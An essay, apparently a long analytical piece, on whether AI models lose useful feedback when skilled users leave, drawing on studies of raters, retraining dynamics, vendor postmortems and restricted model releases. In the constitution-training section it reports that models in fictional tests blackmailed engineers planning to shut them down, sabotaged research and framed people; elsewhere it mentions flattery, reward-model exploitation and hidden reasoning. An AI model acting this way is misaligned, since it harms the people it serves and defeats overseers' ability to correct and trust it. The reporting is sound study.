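A label can be accurate only when one answer is better no matter who reads it. That is true of a drug dose, but whether an answer should be brief, warm or blunt depends on who is asking. Skilled users' votes on style deserve no extra weight, because they reflect the preferences of one group among many.

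Two studies of fiction show how easily skill and taste are confused. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models each imitated the style of famous authors. The judges, who did not know which excerpts came from AI, were 28 readers from leading creative-writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the readers from writing programmes chose the AI's excerpt as the better writing about 27 per cent of the time and the other readers about 57 per cent, going by the study's odds ratios.

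The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, which suggests that they were responding to the same features of the text. Their agreement looks like skill when they judged whether an excerpt resembled the author's style. They preferred the human imitations by a wide margin, while the general readers hardly distinguished between the two. It is harder to say that the general readers were wrong about which excerpt was better written.

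*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that most lay readers cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, while most experts cared more about themes and expressive style. A chatbot that wrote only for the experts would disappoint many of its users.

The disagreement can also shrink as models improve. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's writing, general readers by a larger margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar change among experts, who preferred human writing 82.7 per cent of the time before the extra training and the AI's writing 62.2 per cent of the time after it.

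Much of the feedback that chatbots receive is about preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real users' complaints. It classified only 47.9 per cent as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and the rest as personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Every user knows their own preferences best, so a developer that loses its most skilled users loses no accuracy on these matters. If its model shifts towards the tastes of the users who remain, those users are better off.

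But some apparent differences in values may be noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A rater can be consistent without being skilled, for example by misunderstanding the question in the same way every time. Experts in one field may also be as inconsistent as anyone else about a moral question they have never considered.

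A single vote often combines a factual judgment with a preference. Suppose a doctor gives a thumbs-down to an answer about stopping an antidepressant because it doesn't warn against stopping suddenly and because she finds it too chatty. Her patients need the developer to learn about the missing warning, but they may like the chatty tone. The developer can't tell from the vote alone whether she objected to the missing warning, the tone, or both.

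## Does the loss grow each time a model is retrained?

Developers retrain their models regularly, so a small early loss of feedback could grow into a large one. When skilled users left, the next model would learn from poorer feedback and be worse. More of the remaining skilled users would then notice its mistakes and leave, and the model after that would learn from even poorer feedback.

The cycle occurs only if skilled users leave because the model is getting worse. A tax adviser whose employer buys a business plan would have left no matter how good the public model was. Departures like hers can still do damage each time the model is retrained, but that damage doesn't cause more of them.

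### Steady departures over several rounds

The earlier example of a persuasive error shows how the damage could build up. In that example, 200,000 of the product's million users are skilled. Skilled users choose the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else does so 45 per cent of the time. Suppose half of the remaining skilled users leave between each round of training and the next, and nobody else leaves.

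The last column of the table shows a model that starts out equally likely to give the right or wrong answer. Each round of training starts from the previous model and multiplies the odds of the right answer by the ratio of right votes to wrong ones, as ideal training does with a penalty weight of one.

| Round | Skilled users | Share of all users | Accuracy of all votes together | Chance that the model answers correctly |
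|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 20% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 11.1% | 50% | 54% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 5.9% | 47.6% | 52% |
| 4 | 25,000 | 3.0% | 46.4% | 48% |

Whether the loss grows depends partly on how the developer retrains the model. The votes lose less accuracy each time (4 points, then 2.4, then 1.3), and their accuracy can't fall below 45 per cent, which is the accuracy of the users who stay. But the model can keep getting worse after users stop leaving. If nobody left after round four, five more rounds with the same voters would cut the model's chance of a right answer to 31 per cent, because each round would push it further towards the same mistake. If the developer started from the original model each time, the chance would stay at 46 per cent.

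Growth in the number of users can also lower the votes' combined accuracy, even if nobody leaves. If a million ordinary users join, skilled users make up 10 per cent of the total, and accuracy falls to 49.5 per cent. The developer still has all 200,000 skilled users, and if it can identify them, it can get back to 54 per cent by counting each of their votes 2.25 times. With only 50,000 skilled users left, as in round three, it would have to count each of their votes four times.

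Extra weight can't replace missing reports, though. In a small field, the few experts can still report a mistake no matter how many beginners join, but if most of those experts leave, the mistake may go unreported.

### Training on the people who stay

The example so far assumes that half the skilled users leave whatever the model does. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when departures depend on how well a system works. In their model, users belong to groups, and fewer members of a group stay when the system makes more errors for them:

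users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The developer trains the model on data from current users, aiming for the lowest average error. In one simulation, two groups started at the same size and the system served both equally well. Chance differences in accuracy then made one group slightly smaller, so training favoured the other, and more of the smaller group left. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplied almost none of the data and had a high error rate.

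A simpler case shows why. Suppose a system has to pick one number, and half its users want −1 while the other half want 1. Each user's loss L is the squared distance from the number they want, and a share e^(−L) of users stays. The best compromise is 0, which keeps 37 per cent of each group. If one group becomes slightly larger, the average moves towards the number that group wants, and the difference in size between the groups grows by about 10 per cent a round (3/e ≈ 1.10).

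The cycle starts only under some assumptions. If the share of users who stay is e^(−2L), only 14 per cent remain each round, and newcomers drawn equally from both groups replace the rest. The difference in size between the groups then shrinks by about a third each round. A product with very high turnover can therefore be more stable than one whose users mostly stay.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems, which suggest the next word as someone types. They trained the systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system.

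Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate who would stay over many rounds, rather than following these people over time. They also tried a training method that gives more weight to the examples a system handles worst. In the simulation, this raised the share of African-American English users who stayed from 70 to 85 per cent and slightly lowered the share for the other group.

This method doesn't require the developer to know which group each user belongs to, which would help if the developer can't tell which users are experts. But an expert's correct vote and a careless user's wrong vote can both look like examples the system handles badly. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their guarantees weaken when the data are noisy or deliberately corrupted.

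The larger problem with applying this work to skilled users is that its groups want different things. When one group shrinks, the system gets worse for that group and better for the one that stays. The worry about AI is that the people who stay are worse off, because the users who left could recognise answers that were wrong for everyone. So this work shows how a small imbalance can grow, but not that it would harm the remaining users.

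### When users can go to a competitor

People who leave one chatbot usually switch to another, whose developer can then learn from them. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) modelled several services at once in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. Users moved towards the services that made fewer errors for them, and each service reduced its errors on the users it had. Total error across all users never rose, and in nearly every stable outcome each group of users ended up with a single service.

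On this account, leaving can be good for users as a whole, but not necessarily for every group. When Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and kept adding services, the total error fell while some groups ended up worse off. They assumed that every service has plenty of accurate data about the users it serves, so their model doesn't cover cases where the remaining users can't tell when an answer is wrong.

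*Competing AI* (Ginart et al., 2020) describes simulations in which data are limited and each user gives one correct example to the service they choose. Compared with services that received the same number of examples from random users, these services became better for their own kind of user but worse for the general population. Users got the most accurate predictions with a moderate number of services, 16 in one test, because having too many left each service without enough data.

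A service also can't learn to help people who never use it, and they stay away because it can't help them. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) call this the overspecialisation trap in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. They proved that when at least half of users' choices depend on fixed preferences, such as brand loyalty, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the whole population even though a good model exists.

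The proposed solution is to learn from competitors' answers. In a test using census data, one service predicted whether people had jobs with about 60 per cent accuracy. After it also trained on the answers of whichever competitor each type of person preferred, its accuracy rose to about 78 per cent, roughly one percentage point below a model trained on everyone. As few as 50 of these answers produced most of the improvement.

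The study used simulated preferences and models far simpler than a chatbot. Still, the result suggests that this method could help a public model recover some of what it loses when doctors move to a specialist medical model, but only if the public model's developer can query the specialist model. The copied answers would include the specialist model's mistakes.

### When users learn from the model

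Feedback can also get worse without anyone leaving, if users pick up mistakes from a model and then approve of the same mistakes in its next version. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar loop in people's beliefs, in which an AI learns what its users believe and passes a combined view back to them. In this model, users become too confident because they treat the combined view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI.

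The whole group settles on a false belief if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust here is the weight each side gives to the other's stated belief. With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in each direction is enough. A simulation with 100 AI agents playing the users gave a similar result, with the agents' views converging near one extreme on four political and social topics.

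Evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could examine.

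The people using the site also changed over time, so Qiu and colleagues ran a further test on the most active 1 per cent of users, comparing each person with themselves. All six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage.

None of this tests whether departures make a model worse. Nobody leaves in the mathematical model, and the analysis of real users is meant to exclude the effect of people coming and going. That analysis also measures how varied ideas are, not whether they are correct. But the loop matters for the example of the persuasive error, because users who learn the error from the model would choose the right answer even less often than 45 per cent of the time. Skilled users might then be the only people still correcting it.

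### What would stop the cycle?

Skilled users may come back, and *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) models this by giving people who have left a small chance of returning at each step. In the example, if half of the skilled users present leave each round and 10 per cent of the absent ones return, the number present settles at about 33,000 instead of falling towards zero, but the accuracy of all the votes together is still only 46.8 per cent. Half of the absent skilled users would have to return every round to keep it from falling below 50 per cent.

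Keeping old feedback also slows the decline. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) argues that retraining only on current users works poorly when people choose between services, and gives each service a memory of past data. If the developer in the example trained on the votes from the first three rounds combined, accuracy would be 50.7 per cent instead of 47.6. It would still fall to 49.7 per cent after a fourth round, so memory only delays the problem. Old votes also don't help with a drug released after the pharmacists left.

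A more lasting solution is to train partly on a signal that doesn't depend on who uses the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that even a weak signal like this can eventually outweigh a model's strong influence on its own data, if the developer suitably rescales or restrains the training. For a chatbot, the signal could come from programs that test code or from hired doctors who check medical answers. It would help only with subjects the developer thought to cover.

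Fixed tests can stop a worse version of a model from reaching the public, even if the tests aren't part of training. *Sports Agent* (2026) used the same test to score 30 successive versions of a system that answers questions about sports data. The test showed that fixing one kind of fault sometimes made the system worse at other tasks. The final version scored within half a point of the best one. These updates changed the system's instructions and skills, but the same kind of check works for a retrained model. A fixed test can't reveal a mistake that nobody knew to test for, and skilled users are often the people who find those mistakes.

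Improvements made for business customers could also break the cycle if they reach the public model. The doctors who still use the public product would then have less reason to leave, even though their colleagues have moved to a business plan.

### Has a public model declined in this way?

No known longitudinal evidence shows that a public AI model has declined because its skilled users left. To show this, a study would have to follow skilled users as they left, find that the remaining feedback became less accurate, and establish that this caused later versions of the model to do worse on a fixed test.

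Public models have become worse at some tasks for other reasons. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested two versions of GPT-4 on whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 per cent for the March 2023 version to 51 per cent for the June version, partly because the newer one was less likely to work through problems step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same period. These opposite changes look more like side effects of updates than results of a gradual loss of expert feedback.

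Meta's experience is a counterexample to the idea that retraining a model on data from its users leads to steady decline. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each of eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven increased how many people used the characters and how much they used them.

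Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on conversations from the public, but in only 43.7 per cent on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited flaws in the reward model, and they now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a warning. The next three versions did better.

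Meta's main reward signal came from trained annotators because user reactions were too noisy. This feedback therefore didn't depend on which users stayed. The results also don't show that the model became better aligned, because they measure engagement, which can rise when a model becomes more flattering.

Reviews of the chatbot app Character AI don't show a steady decline either. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews to the version of the app in use at the time. Common phrases included "worse every update", but average ratings rose and fell between May 2023 and September 2025 without a consistent trend. The study didn't follow individual users, so the most demanding ones could have left without affecting the later ratings.

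Complaints that a model is getting worse can also increase when the model hasn't changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models with fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher, so the rise didn't come only from new voters. In 2024, voters who picked an answer chose the stronger model's as often at the end of the period as at the start, so there was no sign that their judgment was getting worse.

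It is less clear whether skilled people leave first when dissatisfied. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) studied online review communities, including two for beer, and found that people who stopped posting had gained expertise more slowly than those who stayed. On Chatbot Arena, however, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. If experienced users of other products also become harder to please, some may leave a public model because it hasn't improved fast enough, even if it hasn't got worse.

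## What still reaches developers after skilled users leave?

Losing skilled users matters much less if developers can get equally good judgments elsewhere. They can pay experts, have a model judge answers against written principles, or train on tasks that a program can check. Users who leave may also keep complaining, and some of their complaints lead to changes in the public model.

### Paying experts

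The most direct way to replace feedback from a pharmacist who has left is to hire another pharmacist to provide it. The developer collects questions about drugs, has the model write two answers to each, and pays the pharmacist to choose between them and explain the choice. The developer then uses the choices to train the reward model in the usual way, and the explanations can help engineers write better examples.

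A small panel of accurate raters can replace many ordinary ratings, since one accurate rater's vote can be as informative as many votes from people who are close to guessing. Meta already relied mainly on trained annotators for its character model.

Panels are less good at finding rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million medical answers a week, and one in 100,000 contains a particular dangerous mistake. If 200 hired doctors each check 50 randomly chosen answers a week, they will find the mistake about once every ten weeks. But 100 users a week receive it. If five of them know enough to spot it, and one in ten of those reports it, the developer will hear about it from users about once every two weeks. User reports would become as rare as the doctors' findings only if four-fifths of the knowledgeable users left.

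The developer can improve the panel's chances of finding the mistake by choosing questions where a mistake would be dangerous, but somebody has to suspect the right subject first. If choosing questions this way made each answer ten times as likely to contain the mistake, the doctors would find it about once a week.

Hired experts also judge advice without using it, so they don't see its results. By contrast, an accountant who follows a chatbot's advice on a client's tax return may learn months later that it was wrong, when the tax office writes to the client.

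### Judging answers against written principles

A developer that writes down what good behaviour looks like can use a model to judge far more answers than a panel of experts could. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used it to improve Claude's behaviour when it works on its own. In fictional tests, models from several companies had sometimes acted very unethically, for example by blackmailing engineers who planned to shut them down.

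The most efficient training material was conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the user's request, starting from a section of the constitution, and revised it. It then drafted an answer under instructions to follow the constitution, reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

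Kutasov and colleagues measured how often the trained models misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in situations like the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its ethical reasoning | 3% |
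| Advice conversations | About 1% |
| Advice conversations without the final rewriting | 19% |

Good behaviour alone helped only a little, but adding the reasons for it helped a great deal. Here a model supplied those reasons without help from skilled users.

More ratings from chatbot users probably wouldn't have prevented this fault. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude's earlier training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those chats, without changing the users' requests, substantially reduced the misbehaviour. The reward model didn't help much either. Using its scores to choose training examples gave worse results than using a simple filter that removed bad behaviour.

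Written principles are a much weaker substitute for factual knowledge. A constitution can require Claude to be careful about medicines, but it doesn't list the maximum dose of every drug. If Claude gets a dose wrong in its first draft, it may well repeat the mistake when it rewrites the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic also give different accounts of how far this kind of training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like the tests reduced misbehaviour in those tests but not in separate automated audits. Training on the advice conversations did better in a broader audit, even though those conversations looked nothing like the tests. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in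 narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the methods that carried over best and tested them on models that are now old. But if Lindsey is right about alignment training in general, a developer that relies on written principles still needs someone to find the situations where the training failed.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even skilled users may therefore miss more of what goes wrong if they read only a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity.

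AI systems can do much of the work of fixing a fault once somebody has worked out how to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on larger models.

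Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. But the study deliberately chose faults that already had public benchmarks. Somebody first had to notice that chatbots flatter people, and then build a test for it. As faults become easier to fix, a skilled user's report of an unmeasured fault becomes more useful relative to another vote on a familiar one.

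### Work that a program can check

For some tasks, the developer doesn't need anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, the assistant writes a function, a program runs it on a set of inputs, and training rewards the assistant if the outputs are correct. The developer can repeat this for millions of answers at little cost, and how well the assistant explains its code doesn't affect whether the code passes.

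Automated checks work for much of programming but much less of law. A program can check that a contract includes a termination clause, but not whether a court would enforce it.

Even with code, a test covers only what its writer thought of. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program to remove duplicates from a customer list. The code passes a test that checks that each email address appears only once. But it keeps each customer's oldest record, and the shop needed the newest one, which has the current mailing address. A programmer who knew what the list was for would notice the mistake, even though the code had received full marks in training.

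### Faults that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude was getting worse, while Anthropic's tests detected nothing unusual. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that deliver Claude's answers, rather than to a change in the model.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the error far more common, and it peaked two days later at 16 per cent of requests. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

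In late August, a wrong setting on some servers began putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, an update exposed a bug in the software that chooses each word or piece of a word. The bug sometimes threw out the most probable choice. It was hard to track down because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The complaints were also confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different systems. At first the complaints looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). They rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to that day's change. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

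Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions". A complaint on social media could alert Anthropic to a problem, but using the feedback button also gave its engineers a conversation to examine. An employer that turns off ratings to protect confidential work therefore makes faults harder to investigate and reduces the training data.

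Many business customers were unlikely to notice these faults. Businesses can use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service instead of directly through Anthropic. On Amazon's service, the routing error affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the 16 per cent peak. On Google's, it affected fewer than one request in 250,000. The other two faults didn't affect either service. If most skilled users had moved to these services, few of them would have seen the bad answers and been able to report them, even with the best contract or account manager.

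Many programmers were still using Anthropic's own service. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

In the spring of 2026, users again noticed problems before Anthropic did, this time with Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made these products worse. On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude reasons by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse.

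At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The bug had also got past human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. GitHub could train Copilot on data from Microsoft's programmers, but employees who use a different version of a product from the public are a poor substitute for users in finding faults.

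Anthropic says it was able to make the repairs because users sent reports from inside Claude Code or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. Writing a reproducible example takes some skill, so this is fairly direct evidence that reports from skilled users are hard to replace, and it is also evidence that skilled users were still sending them.

Newer models may find more of these faults before users do. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the code that had caused the forgetfulness. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

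Anthropic's sales showed no sign of users' dissatisfaction. The company's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April 2026, more than three times the figure at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A company growing that fast can lose many dissatisfied users without seeing it in its accounts.

### Complaining through a contract

A business customer can complain to an account manager, whose job is to keep that customer happy. If the customer spends enough, its threat not to renew may get an engineer's attention faster than thousands of thumbs-down ratings would. But the quickest way to satisfy that customer may not help anyone else.

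Suppose an insurer finds that its claims assistant misreads policies with two start dates. The developer could help the insurer write better instructions, give the assistant a guide to such policies, or train a separate copy of the model for the insurer. Any of these could solve the insurer's problem without correcting the free chatbot.

How far an improvement spreads depends on what the developer changes.

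| What the developer changes | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| One customer's instructions, documents or copy of the model | That customer |
| The settings or instructions in one product | People who use that product |
| The system that delivers the model's answers | Everyone whose requests go through that system |
| The training of a model that the public also uses | The public and business customers |
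| The tests that a new public model must pass | The public, if the tests catch a fault before launch |

In 2025, Anthropic repaired systems that delivered answers to both consumers and businesses, so both groups benefited. The faults of spring 2026 didn't affect the API, so a company that had built its own software on the API had no reason to complain about them. Such a company could have given excellent feedback about the model itself, but it couldn't have helped Anthropic find problems in Claude Code.

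A business's complaint can improve the public model even if the contract bars training on its data. For example, an engineer who learns that the assistant confuses two start dates in an insurance policy can write fictional policies with the same feature and use them as training examples or tests. The developer has most reason to do this when several customers have the same problem. If only one insurer has noticed it, changing the assistant's instructions for that insurer takes less work. Developers publish little about how often business complaints lead to each kind of fix, so it is hard to know how much of this feedback reaches the public model.

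### Feedback that goes to another company

Sometimes the feedback goes to a different developer. If a programmer's settings and contract allow it, the maker of the coding tool Cursor can train its own models on the suggestions she rejects or rewrites. The developer that supplied the original model may never learn which suggestions she kept.

Open-weight models, which Cursor's maker has adopted, make this easier. An application company can download one, train it further on its own users' reactions, and keep the improved version private. Neither the model's original developer nor users of its public chatbot automatically benefit from that training.

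Programmers as a group may lose nothing from this, since their corrections improve the tool they use. People who still ask a general chatbot for code, such as a shop owner who has never heard of Cursor, miss out on those improvements.

The supplier may recover some of the information. An application company that wants better suggestions has a reason to tell the supplier which ones its users reject. If the company switches to a rival's model, the supplier learns that its own model was less attractive, but not whether the cause was quality, speed or price. And if a developer with its own chatbot buys the application company, the feedback could improve that developer's public model instead of the one that lost it.

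### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users without expertise or a contract can also change a developer's mind. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the older model that had flattered users after an April update. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled Reddit almost immediately. Some users had relied on GPT-4o for work, and others felt they had lost a companion. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression.

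OpenAI released GPT-5 on a Thursday. By Sunday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring back GPT-4o. The company kept it available to paying users. Altman said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that by then only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. They protested again, sending thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some tried to build their own versions of the model through the API.

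OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the second protest, but feedback from the model's users had already influenced its replacements. OpenAI says it considered their preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These controls were part of the public product, so people who had never used GPT-4o got them too.

Hirschman expected loyalty to work this way, giving people a reason to speak up before they leave. But loyal users' complaints are a poor guide to a model's faults. The campaigners also objected to GPT-5.2's additional safeguards, which OpenAI had designed to detect possible health concerns and discourage people from forming social relationships with the chatbot. A tax lawyer who catches a wrong filing deadline probably won't campaign about it for months, even though her complaint would do more to make answers accurate.

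OpenAI could also act on the protest quickly because it knew what it had changed and could reverse it, while Anthropic had to find its faults before it could fix them. The difference in speed doesn't prove that either company cares more about one kind of user.

Experts can contribute to public criticism without being regular users. Platformer describes a New York Times investigation of 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who briefly believed he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation said the man appeared to be having a manic episode with psychotic features. The man was in no position to report the problem himself. But journalists can ask experts to review only the conversations that people publish or hand over, and those are unlikely to be typical.

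### When skilled contributors went on strike

In 2023, skilled contributors to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that volunteers help run, organised against the company's policies on AI-generated content. The company had introduced the policies without consulting its moderators. Moderators and other contributors stopped moderating and signed petitions, and some left for Codidact, a similar site governed by its own community. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, which draws on more than 2,000 messages and 14 interviews, found that members had been frustrated for years by their loss of influence over the company's decisions. It interprets the dispute as a case of exit (leaving) and voice (protesting) after loyalty declined.

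The strike began with a small private group of moderators and spread to other users. The strikers already knew one another, had a public site for discussing policy, and did work that the company needed. ChatGPT's best-informed users have none of these advantages. If a thousand tax lawyers each stopped correcting its answers, OpenAI might not notice, and the lawyers wouldn't know about one another.

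AI models are also trained on Stack Exchange, so its decline could remove another substitute for users' feedback. The researchers cite a newsletter's report that Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, now gets about as much new content as when it started in 2008, mostly because of generative AI. Any AI developer could learn from a programmer's correction of a bad answer there, whereas a correction she gives a chatbot under a business contract usually isn't used to train any model.

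### Asking users what they think

Developers can ask users for feedback instead of waiting for complaints. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer it had built to ask 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what scared them, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, one freelancer in the United States credited Claude with piecing together the history behind a correct diagnosis after nine years of misdiagnosis.

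These interviews reach people who would never fill in a feedback form and let them explain themselves at length. But questions about hopes and fears are too broad to uncover a wrong dose or a bad contract clause. Claude also classified the answers, so the researchers might not have noticed if it misread a specialist's complaint.

The same method could gather more specific feedback from experts. Anthropic first tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, partly to understand what its users need. If the interviewer asked each scientist about the last wrong answer a model gave them and how they knew it was wrong, it would collect much of what a thumbs-down leaves out. That could improve the public model only if someone checked the scientists' responses and turned them into tests or training examples.

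Surveys have more trouble reaching people who have left. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey that it linked to people's Claude sessions. Skilled workers were well represented, with about 30 per cent of respondents in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. But Anthropic surveyed only Claude users, and it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the few weeks it studied. A programmer who had mostly switched to another company's assistant could easily have fallen below that minimum.

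A survey of the general public can include people who have stopped using a product. When Anthropic surveyed Americans, only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. That result is about the industry rather than any particular model, but it may help explain why some people who find a serious mistake don't report it.

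## Who checks the models that the public cannot use?

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, only to organisations it has vetted, so a hospital's security engineer can't simply sign up and use it to look for flaws in the hospital's software. People or their employers choose to move to a business plan or an open-weight model, but the developer chooses who can use a restricted model. Nobody else can leave it or complain about its answers.

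Experts who get a restricted version of a model may stop reporting faults in the public one, and the restricted version may keep faults that a larger and more varied group of users would have found. But a developer that picks its users can also pick people who can recognize bad answers.

### Who gets in, and for how long

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. A handful of organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. The first public version, Claude Fable 5, came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview with filters against hacking and dangerous biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

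Anthropic now releases each model of this class in two forms. Fable is available to the public, but only with paid plans. Mythos has looser filters and is for security teams and life scientists whose organisations pass a check, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In September, the life sciences programme was by invitation only, for selected American organisations, Research & Development World reported, but by November organisations doing biomedical research could apply.

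Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon much more briefly. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 28 October that only selected cybersecurity defenders could use the model at first, while Google gathered feedback and worked on its guardrails. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

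| Model | Who could use it at first | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A handful of organisations | After nine weeks, as Fable 5, with filters |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the US government | After 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity defenders | After 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The same day, as Fable 5.2, with filters |

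OpenAI has had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber since at least April. An unnamed source told Axios that month that OpenAI would offer a model similar to Mythos only to a small set of companies through this programme (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2 with a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI evidently still makes a specialised version.

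### An order, a request and a pause

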